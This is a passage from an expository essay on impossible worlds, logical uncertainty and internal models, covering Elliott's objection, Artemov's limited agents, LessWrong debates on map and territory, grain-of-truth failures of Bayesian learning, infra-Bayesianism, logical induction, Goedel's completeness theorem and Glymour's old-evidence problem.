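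Elliott's main objection concerns what the probabilities are assigned to. He calls any set of worlds a proposition, and calls a proposition *expressible* if some sentence is true at exactly the worlds in that set. He assumes a language rich enough to express each of the agent's beliefs. The standard theory of probability requires that if a set of worlds has a probability, so does the set of all the remaining worlds, and that if two sets have probabilities, so does the set of worlds in both.

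If all worlds are possible worlds, "roses are not red" is true at exactly the worlds where "roses are red" is not. But if a world can make any combination of sentences true, then any two sentences are true together at some world. So no sentence, not even "roses are not red", is true at exactly the worlds where "roses are red" is not.

So for each expressible proposition there is an inexpressible one, and an agent with credences in a million expressible propositions also has credences in at least a million that no sentence expresses. Elliott asks what the set of worlds where "roses are red" is not true could represent, if not the proposition that roses are not red. The set must have something to do with roses and redness, but it seems to have no content that an agent could believe.

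One can try to remove the inexpressible propositions with two rules: "not S" is true at exactly the worlds where S is not true, and "S and T" is true at exactly the worlds where S and T are both true. But these rules bring back all of ordinary logic for "not" and "and", however long the sentences. The agent becomes infallible over a huge range of complicated inferences, even if it still makes mistakes with a separate word for "if".

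A different sentence could serve as "not S". Elliott assumes only that the worlds are varied enough that, for any three consistent sentences, there is a world where all three are true and no sentence that flatly contradicts one of them is true. He then shows that the other sentence would have to be logically equivalent to "not S", as "not not not S" is. An agent with such worlds would never make a mistake about adding or removing six "nots" at a time but might make one with two, and there is no reason to believe that real people reason this way.

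Elliott considers several replies. One is to use only the probabilities of the expressible propositions and ignore the others. That is consistent, but it makes the worlds and weights a roundabout way of writing down a list of credences. It also gives up much of what makes probabilities useful, because theorists often derive an agent's credences from its choices or its judgments about which things are more likely, and the theorems they use generally assume that propositions combine in the standard way. Another reply is to accept that some thoughts are inexpressible. Elliott is willing to allow an occasional inexpressible thought, but not as many as there are ordinary thoughts.

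This is a serious objection to using every set of sentences as a world, but it does not affect the two-world treatment of the digit. In that treatment, "odd" is not true only in the world where "not odd" is true, so every set of worlds has a sentence that expresses it.

### Coherent worlds and a limited agent

Many logicians keep the worlds coherent and put the limits in the agent. In *Knowing the Model*, Sergei Artemov (2016) gives a case similar to the digit example. Someone knows the axioms of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, but does not know a theorem F because nobody has proved it yet. Artemov points out that Hintikka's original clause would require a world where the axioms are true and F is false, but no such world is consistent. Artemov proposes that F is true in every world the person considers, but that the person still does not know it.

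To do this, Artemov has to distinguish what the agent knows from what is true in all the remaining worlds. His worlds are complete, consistent descriptions that also include what the agent knows. In the simplest case, there is one world, whose description contains both *p* and "the agent does not know *p*". This is consistent, because people are ignorant of many truths. The original clause would make the agent know *p*, since *p* is true in the only world. Artemov keeps the half of that clause that says whatever the agent knows is true in all the worlds it considers. He drops the other half, that the agent knows whatever is true in all of them. In his view, that half holds only if the agent knows the whole arrangement of worlds and can work out what is true in all of them, an assumption that logicians have usually left unstated.

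A coin toss illustrates the same point without mathematics. Ann is about to bet on the toss. She knows that the coin will land heads or tails, but it has never occurred to her that the stakes are high enough that she needs insurance. She considers only two worlds, heads and tails, and doesn't know that the stakes are high in both. Adding worlds where the stakes are lower would misdescribe her ignorance, because she would then be wondering about the stakes and should buy insurance before playing.

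There are three well-known ways to say what such an agent knows:

- **A list of known sentences.** The agent knows φ if φ is on the list.
- **An awareness set.** The agent knows φ if φ is true in every world it considers and φ is also in a set of sentences of which it is aware.
- **An algorithm.** The agent knows φ if its algorithm answers "yes" when given φ. The algorithm may also answer "no" or "?".

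The algorithm is useful in computer security. An eavesdropper who was logically omniscient could factor any number and so break many codes. Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described a more realistic eavesdropper in 1983. It can split a message into its parts, but it can decrypt a message only if it has the key. Halpern and Pucella represent this eavesdropper with an algorithm that applies these rules to every message it has intercepted. The eavesdropper knows that it has a certain message if the algorithm can extract that message. An awareness set or a list works better if an analyst doesn't know what method an eavesdropper uses and only cares whether it succeeds.

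### When the approaches are equivalent

Earlier results showed that these three approaches and impossible worlds can all represent the same states of knowledge. For any finite list of sentences, even an inconsistent one, and any consistent set of sentences, each approach can describe an agent that knows exactly the sentences on the list while those in the set are true.

A list of known sentences states directly what the agent knows, so there is nothing to prove. An algorithm can represent the same knowledge by answering "yes" to exactly those sentences. With impossible worlds, the agent considers a single world where exactly those sentences are true. In an awareness model, the sentences on the list form the awareness set, and the agent considers no worlds at all. Every sentence is then true in every world the agent considers, because there are none, so only the awareness set limits what the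 agent knows.

Halpern and Pucella show that the equivalence holds only if the agent need not consider any coherent world. If it must consider at least one, neither awareness sets nor impossible worlds can represent an agent that knows "*p* and not *p*", because the contradiction would have to be true in the coherent world. Lists and algorithms still can, because they do not depend on worlds.

Awareness sets and impossible worlds also differ on knowledge of one's own knowledge. If an agent with impossible worlds knows that it knows *p*, then "the agent knows *p*" is true in the coherent world that it considers. So *p* is true in every world it considers, and it knows *p*. An awareness set, however, can differ from world to world. In the actual world, the agent may be aware of "I know *p*" but not of *p*, while in the one world that it considers, it is aware of *p* as well. It then knows that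 it knows *p* without knowing *p*. This can happen only if the agent does not consider the actual world. If the actual world must be among those it considers, whatever it knows is true, and the two approaches are equivalent again.

These differences matter more once probabilities are added, because the agent must then consider some worlds to assign them to. With an awareness set, all those worlds are coherent, so the ordinary axioms of probability hold. Logically equivalent sentences have the same probability, even if the agent is not aware that they are equivalent. Halpern and Pucella prove that with impossible worlds, the only remaining constraint is that each sentence has a probability from 0 to 1. The weights of the worlds still add up to 1, but the probabilities of φ and "not φ" may add up to more or less than 1, because both or neither may be true at an impossible world.

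For Halpern and Pucella, whether impossible worlds are better depends on what the probabilities represent. If they are objective, equivalent sentences *should* have the same probability. But if they describe an agent's own view, the agent may not have noticed that two sentences are equivalent, and awareness sets cannot represent that. The same problem arises with Artemov's theorem F. It is true in all of the person's worlds, so any probability distribution over those worlds gives it probability 1, although the person does not know it and might well bet on it at even odds.

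### Choosing the impossible worlds

Halpern and Pucella give the example of Alice, who does not know whether some number *n* is prime. An awareness set could describe her with a single world where *n* is prime, but she is not aware of it. Her ignorance would then not come from considering it possible that *n* is not prime, which is how she would describe it herself. Describing her with an algorithm would work better, but we would have to say which algorithm she uses, and she may not have one. They find it most natural to give her two worlds, one where *n* is prime and one where it is not.

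That still leaves the choice of worlds, and they complain that philosophers have argued at length about what impossible worlds are but said little about how to come up with them. They suggest that people describe worlds indirectly, as whatever fits certain conditions, instead of listing them one by one, and don't check that everything that fits is possible. Suppose a university has a rule that female students may play sports and another that female faculty members may not. Somebody who imagines the cases these rules allow will include a woman who is both a student and on the faculty. In that world she both may and may not play sports, so it is impossible, although whoever wrote the rules never intended to describe such a world.

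For primes, the recipe starts with the few numbers Alice cares about. For three numbers there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 worlds, one for each combination of prime and not prime. A quick test then removes any world she can easily see is impossible. It would remove a world where 3 is not prime, but it would not settle whether 2^24,036,583 − 1 is prime, which it is, because that number has more than seven million digits. If Alice does more work, the test becomes stricter and removes more worlds.

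These worlds avoid Elliott's problem because "not" and "and" work normally in them and only the arithmetic can be wrong. They also avoid Bjerring's because they are small. They specify which of the numbers are prime but leave out the details of multiplication, so there is no chain of easy steps in which to find a mistake. In this respect they are much more like the internal models of someone betting on a coin than like complete worlds.

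Alice can add some of the missing detail. Suppose the number is a googol plus one, and she asks whether 73 divides it. She now has four worlds instead of two, and can immediately remove the one where the number is prime but divisible by 73. If she does the division, she finds that 73 divides the number, so she can also remove the two worlds where it does not. That leaves only the world where the number is divisible by 73 and not prime.

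## What ties an internal model to the world outside it

Suppose Alice makes a mistake dividing the number by 73 and gets a remainder. She then rules out her only correct world and keeps two in which 73 does not divide the number, neither of which looks wrong to her. If possible worlds are only models that agents build, something still has to make Alice's models mistaken. LessWrong readers pressed shminux and others with similar views on this point.

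### Disagreeing about one coin

Ann thinks the coin under the cup shows heads, and Carl thinks it shows tails. If each were only describing a model in their own head, both could be right, just as one person can be hungry while another is not. They disagree only if both are talking about the same coin. So their beliefs must share some content, although their models differ.

The LessWrong post *The Map-Territory Distinction Creates Confusion* proposes that a belief is true to the extent that it predicts the believer's experience, which defines truth without assuming an external reality. A commenter objected that "the snow is white" and "the snow looks white to me" are different claims, and that colour-blindness matters only to the second. The post's author answered that someone who reasons purely from experience cannot tell the two apart, and that an observer always has to decide what counts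 as white, so aliens without the concept could not understand the sentence.

The aliens example shows that a creature needs certain concepts to think about white snow, but not that the thought is about the creature. Another commenter noted that people can build cameras and define colours by measurements of light, including light their own eyes cannot distinguish.

Someone who wants only models has a better reply, which is that Ann and Carl's disagreement could consist in their different expectations. Ann expects to see heads when the cup comes off, and Carl expects to see tails. But each prediction is about what that person will see, so the two conflict only if both people look under the same cup, and that cup is outside both their heads. This refutes the view that there is nothing beyond the models, but not the modest claim, which already allows for a real coin.

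### What makes a model wrong

Shminux's main critic in the comments on *Decisions are not about changing the world* objected to replacing "true" with "useful" because what is useful depends on what is true. A model that includes choices can get people a better future if they can steer towards one, but it makes no difference to their future if everything is already fixed. Nobody can work out how much good the model does without knowing which is the case. Shminux said he did not see how this followed, but the point also holds in simpler cases. If Ann bets on heads, the bet is useful to her because the coin shows heads.

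A model can be wrong without ever surprising anyone. This is a problem for people who try to explain error through experience alone, by saying that a model is wrong if it leads to surprises. A commenter on the map-territory post gave the example of a broken clock that always shows ten. Somebody who happens to look at it at ten o'clock makes an accurate prediction from a bad map. Defenders of usefulness can answer that the clock will mislead its owner at eleven. But if somebody smashes it at one minute past ten, it never surprises anyone, even though it wasn't keeping time. To explain why it was a bad map, they have to say that it *would* have been wrong at eleven, which is a claim about the clock and not about anybody's experience.

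Another commenter defended an objective world using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to four fixed rules. An N-by-N grid has N² cells, so a list of N² entries for each time step describes everything that happens in it. A big enough grid can contain a working computer, and perhaps observers made of cells. In the commenter's dialogue, one inhabitant says that a complete list of this kind exists for their grid. A second demands all the entries and calls the list nonsense when the first cannot supply them. The first inhabitant seems to be right, since someone can know the rules the entries obey without knowing the entries.

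The post's author at first answered that this inhabitant was right only by coincidence. The commenter replied that the inhabitant could treat the list as a hypothesis, test its predictions and grow more confident each time one came true, so being right would not be a coincidence. The author accepted that people can infer an external reality this way, and objected only to assuming one at the start. The author thereby conceded most of what the commenter wanted, and they still disagreed only about the order in which to justify beliefs.

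A match between a model and the world is still not enough for knowledge. The rings of an old tree match the rainfall of past summers more closely than any forester's memory does, but the tree knows nothing about rain. An account of knowledge must also cover what the agent can do with the match, such as predict or plan, so prediction does have a place in it. One commenter recommended using correspondence, prediction and coherence together, checking each against the others and dropping whichever does badly. This is sensible advice for finding out what is true, but it doesn't define truth.

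### Chance

If the laws of physics are indeterministic, a radioactive atom that decayed in the past hour could have stayed intact. Shminux's critic argued that this other outcome was therefore a real possibility, which shminux could not dismiss as a feature of somebody's model. The argument also applies to things larger than atoms, because physicists can make large, visible records of what single particles do.

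Shminux accepted the point about records but said it gives nobody free choice, because the observer does not choose the outcome. That is a fair remark about free will, but the argument was about possibilities. He also said that physics contains only laws, deterministic or probabilistic, and that "need" is a human concept. The critic replied that a probabilistic law already allows more than one outcome, whatever people call it, and shminux then ended the exchange.

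If there is real chance, the critic is right. A law that gives an atom an even chance of decaying within the hour describes the atom, and would still do so if there were no observers. But the critic admitted that science has not settled whether the world is deterministic. In Everett's theory, for example, the equations are deterministic, and both outcomes happen in different branches.

The argument also covers only a few of the possibilities that people reason with. The coin under the cup has already landed, so which face is up is no longer a matter of chance, yet Ann must still consider both. The googolth digit of π was never a matter of chance. A real tendency to decay also does not require a complete universe in which the atom decayed, since Stalnaker's abstract ways things might have been would account for it equally well.

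### Worlds as a means of description

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Epistemic Counterparts 3*, takes a position between realism about worlds and shminux's. He uses possible worlds to state what people believe, but thinks it would be "crazy" to suppose that facts about other worlds ultimately make it true that somebody here believes something. In his simplest example, "Hydrangeas can grow here" means roughly that hydrangeas grow here in some world with the same climate and soil. On the version of the view he likes, the climate and soil of this world make the sentence true. The other world is a "middle step" that helps us say what the sentence requires.

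Numbers describe temperatures in much the same way. A room's temperature depends on how its molecules are moving, whether people call it 20 degrees Celsius or 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The choice of scale doesn't affect whether the room is warmer than the cellar. Likewise, one person can describe Ann's uncertainty with two worlds and another can use four, by adding whether the coin is magnetic, but their choice doesn't affect how Ann would bet.

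Schwarz holds that a state of Ann's is a belief because of its *functional profile*, which is roughly what normally causes the state and what it leads her to do. Seeing wet windows may cause her to believe that it is raining, and that belief leads her to take an umbrella if she wants to stay dry. A world fits her belief if it is the way her state represents it. Schwarz favors giving profiles to whole states of belief, described with possible worlds, and credits Lewis with outlining the main steps in 1974. He finds this more promising than giving a separate profile for believing each sentence, which he thinks nobody has managed.

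A reader objected that the problems Schwarz finds in the sentence-by-sentence account concern how people *report* beliefs, and that the brain might still store sentences in an inner language. The context of a conversation would then determine which of those sentences a report is about. Schwarz conceded that he might have been arguing against a strawman. His concession affects how best to describe beliefs, but it gives no reason to return to the idea that other worlds make beliefs what they are.

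This position suggests that Ann's and Carl's states are about the same coin because the coin is connected to both of them. It can change what each of them believes when the cup comes off, and it determines which of their bets pays. The position also makes impossible worlds less alarming. If worlds only serve to describe, we can use a world with the wrong digit of π to describe somebody's hesitation without having to accept that such a world exists. The description must still fit what the person would do, and Elliott's objections show how easily a large stock of impossible worlds goes beyond what that behavior supports.

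### When the truth is not on the list

Standard Bayesian theory assures an agent that it will end up with a good model if the true environment is among the hypotheses it considers, a condition called *realizability*. Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* explains that, for a countable list of hypotheses, the agent's starting credence in the true one only has to be above zero. Such a prior has a "grain of truth". Blackwell and Dubins's merging-of-opinions theorem then shows that the agent's predictions will come to match what happens, as long as it keeps to the same policy.

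An agent with a few partial models may have no grain of truth. For example, a coin might strictly alternate, starting with heads, while the agent considers only three models. In all three, the tosses are independent and the probability of heads is fixed, at 0.3 in the first, 0.5 in the second and 0.7 in the third. The agent begins with a credence of 1/3 in each.

1. After an even number of tosses, say 2*n*, the agent has seen *n* heads and *n* tails.
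2. The model with bias 0.5 gives this sequence a probability of (0.5 × 0.5)ⁿ = 0.25ⁿ.
3. The models with biases 0.3 and 0.7 each give it (0.3 × 0.7)ⁿ = 0.21ⁿ.
4. So each pair of tosses multiplies the credence in either of these models, relative to the credence in 0.5, by 0.21/0.25 = 0.84.

| Tosses seen | Credence in 0.3 | Credence in 0.5 | Credence in 0.7 | Probability given to heads next | What comes next |
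|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | Heads |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.55 | Tails |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.50 | Heads |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.50 | Heads |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.50 | Heads |

After 100 tosses, the agent is more than 99.9% sure that the coin is fair. It never notices the pattern, because in all of its models each toss is independent of the last. After an odd number of tosses, it has seen one more head than tails, so it considers heads slightly more likely, but the next toss is always tails. Somebody who knows the pattern can bet against the agent at even odds and win every time.

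A tiny grain of truth in the agent's prior would have been enough. If the agent had also given "strictly alternating, heads first" a credence of one in a million, that credence would have risen to about 0.7 after 20 tosses and above 0.999 after 30. The agent has to have thought of the right explanation beforehand, as in the case of the magician who swaps the coin.

This agent's credences at least settle down. Gelb describes a sequence of one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the one before. Her agent considers every possible bias, and its predictions never settle on this sequence. The agent with three models does worse. After 127 tosses, the last 64 of them heads, it is more than 99.9% sure that the coin favours heads. After the next 128 tosses, all tails, it is even surer that the coin favours tails, but the 256 tosses after that are all heads.

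There is still a limit on how much worse the agent can predict than any one of its hypotheses. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, part of a series by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, compares hypotheses to experts whom the agent trusts to different degrees. Suppose a forecaster who gave probability *p* to what happened loses log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a forecaster who gave 1/2 loses one bit. The agent's probability for a whole sequence is a weighted sum of its hypotheses' probabilities, so it is at least π(*h*) times the probability that any hypothesis *h* gave, where π(*h*) is the agent's starting credence in *h*. The agent's total loss therefore exceeds that of *h* by at most log₂(1/π(*h*)) bits. With three equally credible models, this is about 1.6 bits, however long the sequence. After 100 tosses of the alternating coin, the fair model has lost 100 bits and the agent about 101.6, while a forecaster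 who knew the pattern would have lost none.

The agent does nearly as well as the best model on its list, but that model may not be good. According to MIRI, without realizability an agent's credences can swing back and forth forever, its probabilities can fail to match frequencies, and it can misjudge averages, hidden quantities, and what causes what.

An agent inside the world it is learning about is too small to hold an exact model of everything, including itself, so it almost has to rely on inexact models. A commenter on Gelb's post doubted that learning always requires an exact model. Suppose a machine takes any network of dots and lines and reports either the size of the largest group of dots all linked to one another, or the size of the largest group with no links at all. Both are very hard to compute for big networks. But a learner can tell which machine it has by submitting a network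 of 50 dots with every pair linked, since one machine would report 50 and the other 1. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that no list of hypotheses that people could write down and an agent could learn from will include an exact description of the universe. That seems right, but the example shows that an agent can sometimes learn which description is correct without being able to work out most of what it implies.

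### Hypotheses that leave things open

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed *infra-Bayesianism* to deal with environments that fit none of the agent's complete hypotheses. In an interview on the AXRP podcast, Kosoy complains that Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity", because every hypothesis they can work with is simple enough for them to compute. In the basic version of her theory, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The set is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. One such hypothesis might specify that every second bit of a sequence is 0 and leave the other bits unspecified, since they may follow a rule too complicated for any computer.

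For the alternating coin, an agent could consider the hypothesis that every odd-numbered toss lands heads, which leaves the even-numbered tosses open. Suppose it can bet a dollar at even odds on each toss, or decline, and it judges each option by the worst result the hypothesis allows. It bets on heads at odd-numbered tosses because the hypothesis guarantees a win. It declines at even-numbered tosses because either bet could lose every time. Using this true but incomplete hypothesis, the agent wins 50 dollars over 100 tosses. An agent that knew the whole pattern would win 100.

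Averaging over the set would lose this caution, as an example of Gelb's shows. A predictor called Omega has two questions, each equally likely to have the answer yes or no. It asks Bob one of them, and he may bet on the answer or decline. He gains $1.10 if he is right and loses $1 if wrong. Bob is an ordinary Bayesian who assumes his bet has no bearing on the answer, so he expects to gain 5 cents on average. But Omega foresees his bets and asks a question he will get wrong if there is one. He would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time, so on average he loses 0.75 × $1 − 0.25 × $1.10 = 47.5 cents. Ingrid, who uses infra-Bayesianism, leaves open how Omega picks the question. Whatever bets she considers, her set includes a way of picking that makes her lose on average, so she declines.

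An infra-Bayesian agent still needs a true hypothesis, even though its hypotheses are sets. It has a prior over these sets, and Kosoy promises that if the real world lies inside one of them, the agent will learn this and exploit it. A true partial description is much easier to have than a true complete one, but a description that leaves nearly everything open guarantees very little.

Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gives a more precise guarantee for a learner that repeatedly chooses among options, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. Suppose the true hypothesis only narrows machine A's average payout to between 40 and 90 cents a round, and machine B's to between 50 and 60. The best guaranteed average is then 50 cents, from B. A learner that does not start out knowing the true hypothesis falls short of this amount at first, but its total shortfall after *T* rounds grows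 only in proportion to √*T*, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. The guarantee does not extend to 90 cents, even if A would have paid that all along.

In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) found a special case in which a learner can achieve nearly this rate with a reasonable amount of computation. Several slightly more general cases are NP-hard, which means nobody knows a fast method for them and most experts doubt one exists. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind, for simple problems with a limited number of outcomes. In an environment that left some probabilities open, its worst-case shortfall was smaller than that of standard learning agents. These are early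 results in small settings. An agent that plans for the worst will also sometimes turn down a bet it would have won.

### Evidence and vocabulary

Physics could settle part of the dispute over internal models. An experiment favouring a theory with real chance over Everett's would support the critic's claim that some unrealised outcomes were possible independently of anyone's model, while a result favouring Everett's theory would remove the premise of the critic's argument. Experience with agents that have only partial models also matters, because it shows how much of the truth a list must contain before the agent can rely on it.

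Other parts are a choice of words. If shminux counts a model as useful only when it would succeed on every occasion, observed or not, then he and his critic will call the same models good, and it matters little whether they say "useful" or "true". If he counts only observed occasions, they disagree about the smashed clock, and no observation of the clock can settle that. Calling Ann's two descriptions of the coin "possible worlds" is also harmless, as long as nobody concludes from the name that both exist or could have existed.

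Alice's remainder is a harder case. No physical event made it wrong, and 73 necessarily divides a googol plus one. A friend who repeats the division can convince her of the mistake, but only by showing her a calculation she could have done correctly herself.

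## What a proof removes from the possibilities

The friend who repeats Alice's division tells her nothing new about the outside world, but he changes how she should bet. Savage saw that his theory could not account for this. In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), he considers someone who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. The theory requires people to act on everything that follows from what they know, so this person must compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize.

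Suppose the prize for naming the digit's parity is $10. A guess is worth $5 on average, and a computation makes the $10 certain, so the computation is worth buying at any price below $5. Savage's theory does not allow this calculation, because it requires a credence of 0 or 1 in "odd", and someone that certain has no reason to pay for a computation. Savage asked whether allowing for the cost of thinking could improve the theory or would lead to paradox. *Depth-Bounded Logic for Realistic Agents* (2013) quotes his remark that he was inclined to expect a paradox but could not demonstrate one. One likely source of trouble is that working out whether a computation is worth its price takes another computation, which also has a price.

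### Possible until somebody rules it out

Hacking replied to Savage in the same year and pointed out that the problem arises wherever one thing follows logically from another, not just with π. He proposed to change what counts as possible. Someone can know *p*, know "if *p*, then *q*" and know how to draw the conclusion, yet not know *q* because they have never put the two together. For this person, "not *q*" is still possible. On Hacking's proposal, a logical truth need not have probability 1 until the person knows that it is a logical truth, and *q* need not be at least as probable as *p* until the person knows that *p* implies *q*.

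This standard is more lenient than the one Hacking applied to the mate of the salvage ship. By Hacking's standard, the mate spoke falsely because a better look at the log would have corrected him. The two standards are compatible if one is for judging whether a statement is true and the other is for deciding how to act. The truth of the mate's statement can depend on evidence he overlooked, but he had to act on what he had worked out so far.

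The proposal also changes the Dutch book argument for the axioms of probability. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens, and the argument says that only people whose credences obey the axioms are safe from one. Suppose somebody pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the googolth digit of π is odd, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is even. They have paid $1.20 and will get back $1 either way, which they could have worked out without knowing anything about π. Now suppose they buy only the "odd" ticket, for 50 cents, and the digit is even. This bet also loses in every possible world, so it is a Dutch book on the usual definition, but only a bookmaker who had computed the digit could know that. If we instead require a loss in every case the person has not yet ruled out, buying both tickets is still a mistake, but buying only the "odd" ticket is not.

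In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) call Hacking's approach similar in spirit to their own but find his methods unsatisfactory. They object that proposals of this kind, which relax a rule until somebody proves an implication, do not specify what the probabilities should be before then. That is true, but Hacking's proposal does explain what it means for an unproved statement to be possible, namely that the person has not yet ruled it out.

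Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein use the same idea in a 2015 paper on logical uncertainty. They imagine a box containing an elaborate machine, which takes in a ball and drops it from one of two chutes. Ordinary probability theory handles uncertainty about which machine is in the box. But someone could know every lever and spring in the machine without having worked out where the ball will go. The paper's abstract, which MIRI's *New report* reproduces, gives the example of a reasoner who knows a programming language and a program written in it but not what the program outputs.

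Suppose the program prints the parity of the 87,653rd digit of π, an example that Garrabrant and colleagues use. The program's text and the language's rules determine whether it prints "odd" or "even", but the reasoner cannot tell which output is logically impossible, so it has to consider both. Soares and Fallenstein call such cases "impossible possibilities".

An agent can treat a statement as possible in this sense without accepting everything that follows from it. LessWrong gives the example of someone considering a bet on a false mathematical statement that they give a credence of 0.5. If they accepted every consequence, they should be willing to pay half a billion dollars to take the bet, because anything follows from a contradiction, and so the false statement and the axioms together imply that the bet will win them a billion. To avoid this, the agent has to keep the statement as a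 label, "true" or "false", and use only the consequences it has derived.

### Four truth assignments

A *truth assignment* is a set of such labels, one for each sentence the agent is considering. It may contain a contradiction that nobody has found yet. Garrabrant and colleagues call every truth assignment a "world", but most assignments do not describe a possible world.

Each of Alice's four worlds is a truth assignment to two sentences, φ ("73 divides a googol plus one") and ψ ("a googol plus one is not prime"). If she starts by giving the four worlds equal weight, her two narrowing steps change the weights as follows.

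| φ | ψ | At first | After a proof of "if φ, then ψ" | After a proof of φ as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 |
| True | False | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| False | True | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| False | False | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| **Credence in ψ** | | **1/2** | **2/3** | **1** |

Proving "if φ, then ψ" removes the assignment in which φ is true and ψ is false, and the other three keep their relative weights. Proving φ then leaves only the assignment in which both sentences are true.

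Nobody has observed anything or proved ψ directly. The arithmetic is the same as when an agent lifts a cup and rules out the world where the coin landed tails, but the assignments that the proof removes never described a way things could have been.

The equal weights are only for illustration. If Alice knew nothing about φ except that one number in 73 is divisible by 73, her credence in φ would start at 1/73. Once she had checked that neither 2 nor 3 divides the number, her credence in ψ would be about 76/77. If she treats φ and ψ as unrelated, the implication raises her credence in ψ only from 0.9870 to 0.9872, because she gave hardly any weight to the assignment it removes. After a proof of φ, her credence in ψ is 1 whatever weights she began with, as long as she gave some weight to both sentences being true.

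The implication also lowers the credence in φ in the table, from 1/2 to 1/3. This makes some sense, because φ now requires ψ to be true as well. But it causes trouble for an agent that only removes assignments. Suppose the agent next proves "if χ, then φ", where χ is a new sentence to which it had given credence 1/2, independently of φ. This removes half the weight from the assignments where φ is false, and the credence in φ returns to 1/2. A proof that φ implies another new sentence lowers it to 1/3 again. If these two kinds of proof keep alternating, the credence goes up and down forever and depends on which kind the agent happened to prove last. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes this objection to putting weights on both sides of a question until a proof rules one out. Although every removal is correct, removing assignments is not enough to give sensible credences before a question is settled.

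### Unproved theorems and independent statements

Agents sometimes fail to settle a statement because they have not found the proof, and sometimes because there is no proof to find. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem of 1929 explains how these cases differ. It concerns first-order logic, the standard logic of "every" and "some":

A sentence has a proof from some axioms if and only if it is true in every structure where those axioms are true.

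"Has a proof" means that a proof exists, whether or not anybody has written it down. A statement is *independent* of the axioms if they neither prove nor refute it. By Gödel's completeness theorem, there is then a structure where the axioms and the statement are all true, and another where the axioms are true but the statement is false. If the axioms prove the statement, there is no structure where they are true and it is false, even if nobody ever finds the proof.

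Euclid's parallel postulate is independent of his other axioms. In its usual modern form, the postulate is that through a point not on a given line there is exactly one line that never meets the given one. Geometers tried for about two thousand years to derive it from the other axioms. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians described the hyperbolic plane, where the other axioms are true but infinitely many lines through the point never meet the given line. Further deduction from those axioms could never have removed the assignment in which the postulate is false, because that assignment correctly describes the hyperbolic plane.

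The googolth digit of π is either even or odd, and a calculation would refute the wrong answer. The wrong answer is therefore false in every structure where the axioms of arithmetic are true. An agent's truth assignments can still include it, but only until somebody finishes the calculation.

Goodstein's theorem, that every Goodstein sequence eventually reaches 0, is an independent but true statement about whole numbers. To make a Goodstein sequence, write a number using powers of 2, with the exponents also written this way. Change every 2 to a 3 and subtract 1, then write the result using powers of 3, change every 3 to a 4 and subtract 1, and so on. If you start from 4, which is 2², the next number is 3³ − 1 = 26, followed by 41 and 60. This sequence takes more steps to reach 0 than anyone could write out. Reuben Goodstein proved the theorem in 1944 using infinite sets. Laurie Kirby and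 Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that the Peano axioms alone cannot prove it.

Gödel's completeness theorem therefore implies that there is a structure where the Peano axioms are true and Goodstein's theorem is false. This structure contains 0, 1, 2 and so on, and further objects that come after all of them. Any exception to Goodstein's theorem is one of these further objects, since the sequence for each ordinary number reaches 0.

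An agent usually cannot tell which case it is in. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can decide whether a given sentence has a proof. An agent that has found neither a proof nor a refutation must therefore allow that it has missed a proof, that it has missed a refutation, or that the sentence is independent. It can rule out independence for the digit of π, because a finite calculation would settle it. For claims like Goldbach's conjecture, a finite calculation would expose any exception. Such a claim is true if the axioms cannot refute it, so showing that it is independent would also show that it is true.

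For someone who believes that possible worlds exist apart from any agent, proving an arithmetical statement removes no worlds, because the statement was already true in all of them. This holds even for Goodstein's theorem, which is independent of Peano arithmetic. The extra objects in a structure where the theorem fails are not numbers, so there is no world where a number is an exception to it. The parallel postulate can also be a claim about physical space. Space could have been hyperbolic, so that claim is false in some worlds, and we need measurements to find out whether ours is one of them.

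Tegmark's view is unusual because his worlds are mathematical structures. If all of them exist, the structure with an exception to Goodstein's theorem exists too, and an agent could in principle wonder whether it lives in such a structure.

If worlds are internal models, an agent that is unsure about a statement starts with two descriptions, one in which the statement is true and one in which it is false. It has to discard one if somebody finds a proof, but it can keep both indefinitely if the statement is independent of everything it accepts. The agent cannot tell these cases apart beforehand, which supports the idea that it is considering its own descriptions. But whether a description can survive all further reasoning depends on whether some structure fits it, not on the agent. Impossible worlds let the theory keep descriptions that no structure fits until the agent finds out that they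 fail.

### Old evidence for a new theory

Scientists also learn from proofs. Astronomers had known since the middle of the nineteenth century that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory of gravity predicts, by about 43 seconds of arc per century. In November 1915, Albert Einstein calculated that his new theory of gravity implied this extra turning, and he and other physicists took this result as strong support for the theory.

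Clark Glymour, a philosopher of science, argued that a Bayesian cannot make sense of this. Let *h* be Einstein's theory and *e* the observed motion of Mercury. Everybody already knew *e*, so P(*e*) = 1, and the probability of *e* given *h* must also be 1. Bayes' rule then gives:

P(*h* given *e*) = P(*h*) · P(*e* given *h*) / P(*e*) = P(*h*) · 1/1 = P(*h*)

So the evidence does not change the credence in the theory. One could reply that *e* would have raised the credence in *h* if nobody had known about *e*. Garber accepts something like this in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* to explain why Mercury is still good evidence for physicists today, even though thinking about it no longer raises their confidence. But this reply does not explain Einstein's case, because his confidence actually rose in 1915.

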